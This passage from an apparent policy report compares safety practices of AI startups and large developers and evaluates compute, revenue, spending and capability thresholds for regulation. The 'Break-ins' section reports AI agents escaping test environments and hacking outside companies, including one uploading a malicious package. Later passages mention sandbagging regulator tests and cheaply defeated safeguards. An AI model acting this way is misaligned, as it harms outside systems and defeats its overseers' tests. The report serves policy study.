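A startup that builds on a large developer's model may also have better safeguards than its own documents suggest. Nearly all the agents in the index used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which come with their developers' training and filters. But those developers can't test every use. A model that gives safe answers in a chat window might behave differently once a startup lets it read a customer's email and make payments. Only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations that covered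 the agent itself and not just the underlying model, and all four came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

The index leaves out most startups. An agent qualified if it had substantial public interest, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry groups. Staufer and colleagues note that these rules favour well-funded companies and that smaller developers may be different. A startup valued below $1 billion probably has less money for testing than Manus did.

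### What happens inside startups

Surveys and interviews reach more ordinary startups. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) found that 58% of the AI startups surveyed had adopted a set of ethical principles. Startups were more likely to have done so if they had raised money from institutional investors after the seed stage, shared data with a large technology company, or had to comply with privacy rules.

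Startups can adopt principles with little effort, so the survey also covered actions that required a sacrifice, such as discarding training data or turning down business. Startups that shared data with large technology companies, and those with experience of the EU's data protection law, were more likely to have taken such steps. Large partners may demand better practice, but they may also choose startups that were already careful. Either way, the result suggests that investors, partners and regulators can affect a startup's precautions while it is still small.

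The startups described their own practices and had an obvious reason to make them sound good. The survey also took place before ChatGPT, and its questions focused more on issues such as bias and privacy than on catastrophic misuse.

Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at startups, non-technology companies and public bodies for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. The interviewees faced many of the same ethical problems as developers at large technology companies, but with less money, no in-house research team to consult and a greater risk that their organisation would fail. The interviews support the argument that small firms have fewer resources for precautions, but they can't show how often this shortage made a product less safe.

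Large companies have specialists, but those specialists don't necessarily have much influence. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied employees responsible for bringing ethics into product development at technology companies. These employees struggled to get attention when colleagues were working towards a launch, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem could also put their careers at risk. A company that often ignores its safety staff therefore takes fewer precautions than the number of staff would suggest.

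Regulation appears to be influencing more organisations. In a survey covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share reporting that no regulation had influenced them fell from 17% to 12%. That is consistent with the link between privacy rules and startups' behaviour, but the figure combines many kinds of organisations, with no separate result for small ones.

### Very large companies and merely large ones

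*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a much bigger sample, made up of the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers searched annual reports and other public documents for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, such as discrimination, fraud and cyberattacks. An AI model classified the passages, and people checked the result for every company and risk.

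Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Of the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Since the 1,000 include the top 100, the share among companies ranked 101 to 1,000 must be about 65%, roughly twice the share in the top 100.

This is good evidence that the very largest listed companies say more about AI risks than somewhat smaller ones, but it isn't evidence about startups, because the sample contains none. Even a company ranked 900th in the world by market value is worth billions of dollars. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and other unlisted developers. The 100 largest companies probably use more AI and publish longer reports, and either would give them more occasions to mention a risk.

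A company can acknowledge a risk without acting on it, for example by copying a standard warning into its annual report, or manage a risk carefully without ever mentioning it. Even among companies that build general-purpose AI, only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, whereas 85% acknowledged discrimination. Experts had judged these companies to be among the organisations most responsible for dealing with such risks.

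### Break-ins during large developers' own tests

Several of the most serious known lapses in safety precautions in 2026 happened at the largest developers. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

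In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

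CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took the top four places in the July index, so a high score did not mean that a company could contain its models during a test.

These incidents don't show that large developers are less careful than startups, because large developers run far more tests of this kind and have the most capable hacking models to test. They also discovered and disclosed some of the incidents themselves. A startup that gave another company's model the same task might not keep the logs needed to notice a break-in, and reporters would be less likely to ask about it. But the incidents do make it less plausible that a large safety budget reliably prevents elementary mistakes,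 such as leaving a test computer connected to the internet.

### Promises that large developers weakened

Large developers have also retreated from some of their safety promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

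ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further, arguing that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments in the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so it has a reason to emphasise such failures, but its account broadly agrees with the institute's.

The developers argue that a pause should be conditional because if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one could take the lead, and the world might be no safer. That argument would apply equally to a startup. But an outsider who relied on the original pledge would have been wrong about what the company would do.

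Broken promises are not fair evidence that large companies are worse, because a company that keeps seven of ten promised precautions has still done more than one that promises none. DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a safety framework by July 2026, so they had none to weaken. Anthropic's framework still earned the highest grade in the index after the changes.

### Is it size, or something that goes with it?

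Country is hard to separate from size in these ratings. In the July index, two of the three small developers are Chinese and the third is French, while five of the six larger companies are American. China's rules influence what its developers do and publish, and the Future of Life Institute judged that Z.ai's grade largely reflected those rules. Staufer and colleagues found a published safety framework for only one of five agents from Chinese companies, but caution that the companies may have undocumented precautions.

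Comparing companies within one country removes most of the apparent advantage of size. In China, Z.ai scored 0.88 on the July index and the vastly larger Alibaba scored 0.87. DeepSeek scored lower than Alibaba on that index but higher on the transparency index, by 32 to 26. Among American companies on the transparency index, Writer scored higher than every large company except IBM, but Midjourney scored higher than none of them. This sample is too small to rule out an effect of size, but it doesn't support a strong one.

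Open release creates a similar problem. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all publish model weights. The July index includes an indicator for preventing fine-tuning from disabling a model's safeguards, and a company that publishes its weights is unlikely to do well on it. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported that open-weight models had behaved worst as agents. Releasing weights might therefore worsen a company's results, whatever its size.

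A company's age matters too, because a young startup has had less time to write policies, hire specialists or learn from its mistakes. Anthropic was only two years old when it published its framework, so being young doesn't make this impossible. But we can't tell from a rating at a single date whether a startup scores badly because it is small or because it is new. AI21 Labs' rise over two years suggests that a company can improve its disclosure without first growing very large.

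The law has also begun to create differences in what companies publish, because California's framework rule covers only the larger frontier developers. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If large developers have better documents partly because legislators exempted small ones, legislators can't use those documents to judge whether small developers would have been less careful under the same rules.

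Testing the models avoids some of these problems, because a test doesn't depend on how much a company publishes. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of getting each one to reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Google has far more employees and revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI, so the result is good evidence that being larger doesn't guarantee stronger safeguards.

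One area of the July index, current harms, relies heavily on test results. It includes four sets of safety benchmarks along with a company's record on privacy, incidents and military use. Z.ai received a C- there, the same grade as Alibaba and better than Meta's D-. But Mistral failed and DeepSeek received a D-, so the small developers did worse on average than the large ones.

There is fairly strong evidence that small developers publish less about catastrophic risks, and weaker evidence that they take fewer precautions. None of it suggests that they are more careful. DeepSeek and Z.ai build some of the most capable open models in the world, so we can't assume that small developers' lower scores matter less because their models are less dangerous.

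None of this evidence covers typical startups, because no index in this section includes a company chosen at random from the thousands of very small firms that do AI research. Researchers could fill much of the gap by buying products from a random sample of small and large companies and testing them all the same way, as Consumer Reports did with six voice-cloning services. They would learn whether the products' safeguards worked, but little about security or internal testing.

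## Do training compute or research spending pick out risky developers better than company size?

Thresholds based on training compute or research spending wrongly flag far fewer companies than thresholds based on company size, because they leave out large companies that only use AI. They are not clearly better at identifying small developers with very capable models. In the spring of 2026, the main compute and spending thresholds would all have missed DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

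### What each side wants from a threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four types, which measure the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself or its impact on the public. Each type has precedents outside AI. American clean-air law requires permits for chemical plants that could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and consumer law limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start with the type that matches the law's purpose.

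For AI, they call generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" and advise against using training compute alone. If a law does use compute, they think it works best as an easy first filter for finding developers that may need closer attention.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using training compute as a filter. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure. Cheating is also hard, because a developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a less capable model. Heim and Koessler would require developers above the threshold to notify the government and test their models. The test results, not the compute, would determine which safeguards the law required.

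Appenzeller and Perault aim instead to spare startups. They prefer revenue thresholds because a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. They suggest that a $100 billion threshold proposed in Texas would probably separate startups from larger companies, and they criticise a $5 million threshold proposed in Colorado because it would cover many startups. Their argument doesn't address which companies are dangerous. A $100 billion threshold would have left out Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026.

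According to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis, the committee added a revenue test to SB 53 for the same reason, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

*More on SB 53* argues that a startup's frontier model is no safer than anyone else's, which is a strong objection to justifying the revenue threshold by risk. It accepts that an exemption has practical benefits, since exempting startups may stop the law from protecting established developers against new competitors. It does not argue for covering more companies, however, because it considers the risks small and the bill's costs greater than its benefits for companies of every size.

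Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to cover companies instead of models and would select those companies by how much they spend on AI research. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

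Ball and Ramakrishnan focus on companies because some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its security. They compare AI developers to banks. American regulators supervise the bank itself because its products change quickly and can become risky overnight if its procedures fail. Regulators approve drugs individually, since a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory.

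California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to cost and compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. He warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. His warning applies just as much to exempting small companies, since they are more likely to build small, specialised models than very expensive ones.

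### Where training compute misleads

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in the same month as Newsom's veto. It did much better than other leading models in mathematics and programming, and better still when it had more time to think. Training compute doesn't reflect the improvement from extra thinking time, because it is the same whether a customer lets the model work on a problem for a minute or runs 100 copies of it for a day.

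OpenAI also released smaller versions of its reasoning models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and programming a few months after o1 came out, and they think it unlikely that any of the mini models took 10^26 operations to train.

A model's training compute also depends on which operations are counted. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", whatever the size of its developer. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to a recital in the Act, the total should include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times.

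Counting later training as well as the main run could put DeepSeek above the EU's line of 10^25 operations. V4-Pro's main training run took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, 3% below the line. Turning V3 into R1 added about 5% to V3's training cost. If V4-Pro's later training added the same share, the total would be about 1.02 × 10^25, just above the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that later training had reached 10% to 20% of the total for some models by 2025.

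A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, so a law with a compute threshold would have to specify whether the repeated work counts. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below it. States could treat these cases differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

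Distillation makes the figures even less informative. DeepSeek's final training run on Meta's Llama 70B took roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, assuming 5,000 tokens per example. That is one five-thousandth of the EU's threshold. A regulator who also wanted to count the earlier computing that went into Llama and the examples would need figures from two companies and would have to decide how much of each company's work to include.

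As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If that amount fell by two-thirds every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss the new model. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of Bommasani and colleagues' report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) warn that efficiency gains and distillation can make compute thresholds obsolete. They also stress that different policies need different criteria for whom they cover.

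Legislators should not necessarily keep lowering the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that as computing gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed threshold, including some with few resources, and that models above it may turn out to be harmless. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models while covering a growing number of harmless ones.

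Narrow models, such as the drug-discovery software that suggested toxic molecules, are the hardest for a general compute threshold to catch. A lower threshold for a specific field can help. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they rely partly on other laws to deal with them.

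### Harmful campaigns on ordinary computers

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that dangerous uses don't always need much computing. Puri took more than 5,000 open language models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each one's scores on six tests, including ones for mathematics and following instructions. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

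Puri then estimated how much computing a single person would need to run several harmful campaigns, including disinformation, personalised scam emails and voice-cloning fraud. Puri modelled each on a real case, with one disinformation campaign matching the 50,000 to 100,000 posts of an automated campaign about Brexit. Puri split each campaign into tasks such as writing a post or generating a voice message, measured the computing each task took on an older Nvidia chip, and varied uncertain details such as message length.

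Most of the simulated campaigns could run on that Nvidia chip or on one in an Apple desktop computer. Ten of the Nvidia chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates. All the models Puri considered were below the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations.

The simulations show that someone could afford to produce the material, but they don't show that it would deceive anyone. Puri assumed these campaigns would use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved such models are good enough. Puri cites research that gives partial support, including an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The leaderboard results are weaker evidence, since developers can tune models to do well on public tests.

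Puri also measured the computing needed to run models, while the EU and California thresholds concern the computing used to train them. The study's imagined attackers use models rather than develop them, so it can't show whether small companies' models are more dangerous than large ones'. It does show that a computing limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop ordinary work such as predicting the structure of proteins, which took more computing than any of them.

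### Testing the lines on twelve developers

The table applies the main thresholds to the ten developers of general-purpose models compared earlier, plus Arcee and Safe Superintelligence, as they stood at the end of April 2026. Each score is the Epoch Capabilities Index score for the developer's highest-scoring model in the earlier comparison. "SB 53's upper tier" means more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue.

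| Developer | Score | EU size class | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | SB 53's upper tier | Over $1 billion in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 159 | Large | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 157 | Large | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 156 | Large | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 155 | Large | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | 152 | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
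| xAI | 147 | Large | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 146 | Small mid-cap | No, by 3% | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | 145 | Large | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | 145 | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 121 | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Arcee | None | SME | No | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | None | SME | No known model | No known model | No | Unclear |

Some of these answers are estimates. Epoch AI has not estimated the training compute of the 2026 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the table is based on the assumption that all four exceeded 10^26 operations. Mistral's entries are based on a 2024 model, so its newer models could be on the other side of some thresholds. Few of the companies publish their research spending. The figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are based on the assumption that the final training run was a tenth of the cost of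 developing a model. At V3's price and efficiency, each company's model would have cost between about $75 million and $165 million to develop, far below $1 billion.

To count misses and false alarms, we assume that a developer needs oversight if its best model scores at least 145, roughly the level of OpenAI's o3 a year earlier. Nine of the twelve developers meet that standard. We also assume that each threshold determines whether a company has any duties, although the EU's size classes only reduce paperwork and fines.

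| Companies the line would cover | Misses among nine capable developers | False alarms among the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than an SME | 0 to 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Larger than a small mid-cap | 1 to 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Over 10^25 operations | 3 | 0 |
| Over 10^26 operations | 4 | 0 |
| SB 53's upper tier | 4 | 0 |
| Over $1 billion in AI research | 3 | 0 or 1 |

The SME line misses the fewest capable developers. It covers DeepSeek, which had an estimated 300 employees, but could miss it if the true figure was below 250. It might also cover Moonshot and Z.ai, depending on their headcounts.

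SB 53's revenue test makes no difference in this sample, because every developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations also had more than $500 million in revenue. The compute threshold alone excludes Alibaba, whose revenue is far above $500 million.

The counts also depend on the minimum score used to define a capable developer. With a minimum of 150, there are five capable developers, and each compute or spending threshold misses only Moonshot. DeepSeek's V4 might also reach 150, but the table gives the score for the older V3.2. A high score doesn't necessarily mean high risk, because the index doesn't measure safeguards or reach.

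A comparison of individual models gives compute a slight advantage. Six of the models in the earlier comparison have compute estimates and came out between July 2025 and January 2026. Of the 15 pairs they form, the model with more training compute scored higher in nine and lower in five, and one pair tied.

Company size can be tested only on the nine pairs that compare a model from a larger company (xAI, OpenAI or Alibaba) with one from a smaller company (DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot). The larger company's model scored higher in five pairs, lower in three and the same in one. The larger company had also used more compute in all nine, so compute and company size gave the same predictions. Compute can also rank companies of similar size, which a size class can't do. Six models are too few to show which measure is better, and the smaller companies' models came out a few months later, when developers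 had better methods.

### Why twelve developers can't give a rate

The twelve developers are prominent AI companies, not a random sample, so they can show that a threshold misses capable developers but not how often.

The choice of developers makes the size thresholds in particular look more accurate than they are, because most of the companies they would wrongly flag aren't in the table. About 1,800 American companies with at least 250 employees carried out or paid for AI research in 2021. If ten of them had a model as capable as those in the table, a rule that covered all 1,800 would wrongly flag more than 99% of them.

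Revenue alone would be an even worse way to pick out risky developers. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. SB 53 avoids this problem by applying its revenue test only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

Compute and research spending would also leave out the imaginary retailer, which has trained no large model and spends little on AI research.

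A random sample of small companies might also reveal more misses. A ten-person company with a dangerous biological model would probably fall below every threshold in the table, and its model would not appear in an index of general-purpose models.

### When the money arrives, and whose money counts

Whether DeepSeek exceeds a revenue threshold also depends on the year and on which companies' revenue the law counts. Its own revenue was about $7 million in 2025, which would put it below SB 53's revenue threshold throughout 2026. By September 2026 its sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. Even if they had run at that rate from August to December, its 2026 revenue would be about $487 million, so it would stay below the threshold throughout 2027 too.

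SB 53's revenue threshold applies to the combined revenue of companies under the same control, and Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer. If High-Flyer earned more than $700 million in 2025, as one investment director estimated, DeepSeek would probably exceed that threshold in 2026 despite its own tiny sales. It would still have no duties under the law, because its V4-Pro model was trained with far less compute than the law's compute threshold.

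Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover developers sooner, because it counts planned spending. DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in June 2026, and their rule would cover it as soon as it planned to spend over $1 billion on research within the year. The rule might also cover Safe Superintelligence before it released a product. The table would count that as a false alarm, since the company has no score, but a government may want early oversight of a well-funded laboratory that works in private.

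A threshold based on research spending can also miss developers of highly capable models. A developer that spends $900 million a year on research would fall below the $1 billion threshold, even if it put a tenth of that money into one training run. At V3's price and efficiency, that tenth would pay for about 5 × 10^25 operations, more than five times what V4-Pro took. As chips and methods improve, the same budget will buy an even more capable model.

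Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change less quickly than their models. That is plausible for the largest American developers but less convincing for Chinese developers, which reached scores above 145 while apparently spending a small fraction of the amount.

### Testing what the model can do

A law could instead cover any developer whose model shows dangerous abilities in testing, such as finding weaknesses in software. These abilities are much more closely tied to harm than headcount or compute is, and the rule would apply equally to a three-person company and a large one. Bommasani and colleagues consider this approach promising, but note that regulators would first have to agree on which tests to trust.

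Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that this approach would discourage developers from looking for dangers. If the law covers a company only once it discovers that its model can help with a cyberattack, the company has a reason not to check. Puri adds that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the regulator's tests while keeping its harmful abilities. Both objections are much stronger when companies choose and run their own tests than when an independent organisation does.

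Timing is harder to fix because a thief can steal a model as soon as training ends, before anyone has tested the finished version, and a developer can use it internally before release. A law meant to protect unreleased models therefore also needs a measure available earlier.

Cost is another obstacle. If a thorough test cost $100,000, testing one model from each of the roughly 50,000 American companies that did AI research in 2021 would cost about $5 billion. Testing only 50 models above a compute threshold would cost $5 million. This saving is the main reason to combine the two measures. Heim and Koessler suggest doing so, as do Bommasani and colleagues.

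A filter that triggers only a test can also be set much lower than a threshold that triggers every duty at once. In the sample of twelve, a filter of 10^24 operations would catch all nine capable developers, assuming that Moonshot's newest model used at least about as much compute as its predecessor. It would also catch Arcee and Mistral, but each would need only a test unless the result was worrying. It would still miss narrow models and many modified ones, since removing a model's refusals takes almost no compute.

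Another option is to combine capability with several measures of size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (California Attorney General), a proposed ballot measure, lists six size criteria, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI. Safe Superintelligence exceeds the figures for valuation and money raised. A company would also need to control AI systems above a capability threshold set by a new state commission (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). This approach would cover rich laboratories before they had any sales, but a poorly funded company with a dangerous model would still be exempt because it wouldn't meet the size criteria.

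### Counting users

The number of users is a better guide than company size to harms that grow with reach, such as bad advice from a chatbot. The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes stricter duties on social networks and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models.

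A threshold as high as 45 million EU users would miss several of the harmful products described earlier. Character.AI had roughly 20 million monthly users in 2024, so it would have been exempt even if they had all lived in the EU. The nudify site ClothOff had about 2 million visits in a month. A user count also doesn't measure whether a system could help one person cause a disaster.

User numbers also aren't known until after release, so they can't be used for any duty that applies before it, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know them. But for products run on a company's own servers, the count is fairly easy to obtain, and it would distinguish a tiny company with a hugely popular app from one with 50 customers.

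### Letting a regulator decide

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can treat a model as posing systemic risk even if it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Bommasani and colleagues list the factors it can consider, including the model's size, training data, cost, test results and reach. Having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is one sign of high reach. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

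This power could correct the misses in the table. If the Commission thought DeepSeek's V4-Pro or one of Moonshot's models was dangerous enough, it could designate the model without waiting for a new law. Someone has to notice the model first, though. The panel will easily hear about a famous open model, but it may never hear about one that a small company uses privately or sells to a few customers. Companies also can't be sure in advance whether the Commission will designate their models, and deciding case by case takes expert staff.

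California has no equivalent power, only a yearly review of definitions by its Department of Technology. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what the review must consider. The department should favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training or release whether the law will apply to it. Those criteria suit compute and revenue much better than capability tests or user numbers, which are closer to the harm but harder to apply.

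The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's list of required reports (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) shows the deadline but no filed report. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in November (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), still treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices California faces in applying the law.

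Newsom may not wait for the review. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. Standards with no size threshold would not miss a developer just because it was small. But a company with five employees might struggle to pay for independent testing at every stage, so the legislature would still have to decide who pays.
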